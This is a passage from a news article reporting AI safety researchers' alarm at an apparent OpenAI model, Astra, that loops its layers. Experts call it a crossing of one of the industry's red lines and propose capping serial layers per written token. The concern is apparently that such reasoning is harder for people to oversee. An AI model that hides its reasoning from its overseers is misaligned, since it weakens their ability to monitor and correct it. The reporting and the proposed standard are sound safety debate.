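Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other developers could loop their models much further. Kahn also cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing, which would give developers a commercial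 reason to do so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. One could be a maximum number of layers in series per written token, which would apply equally to looped models and very deep ordinary ones.
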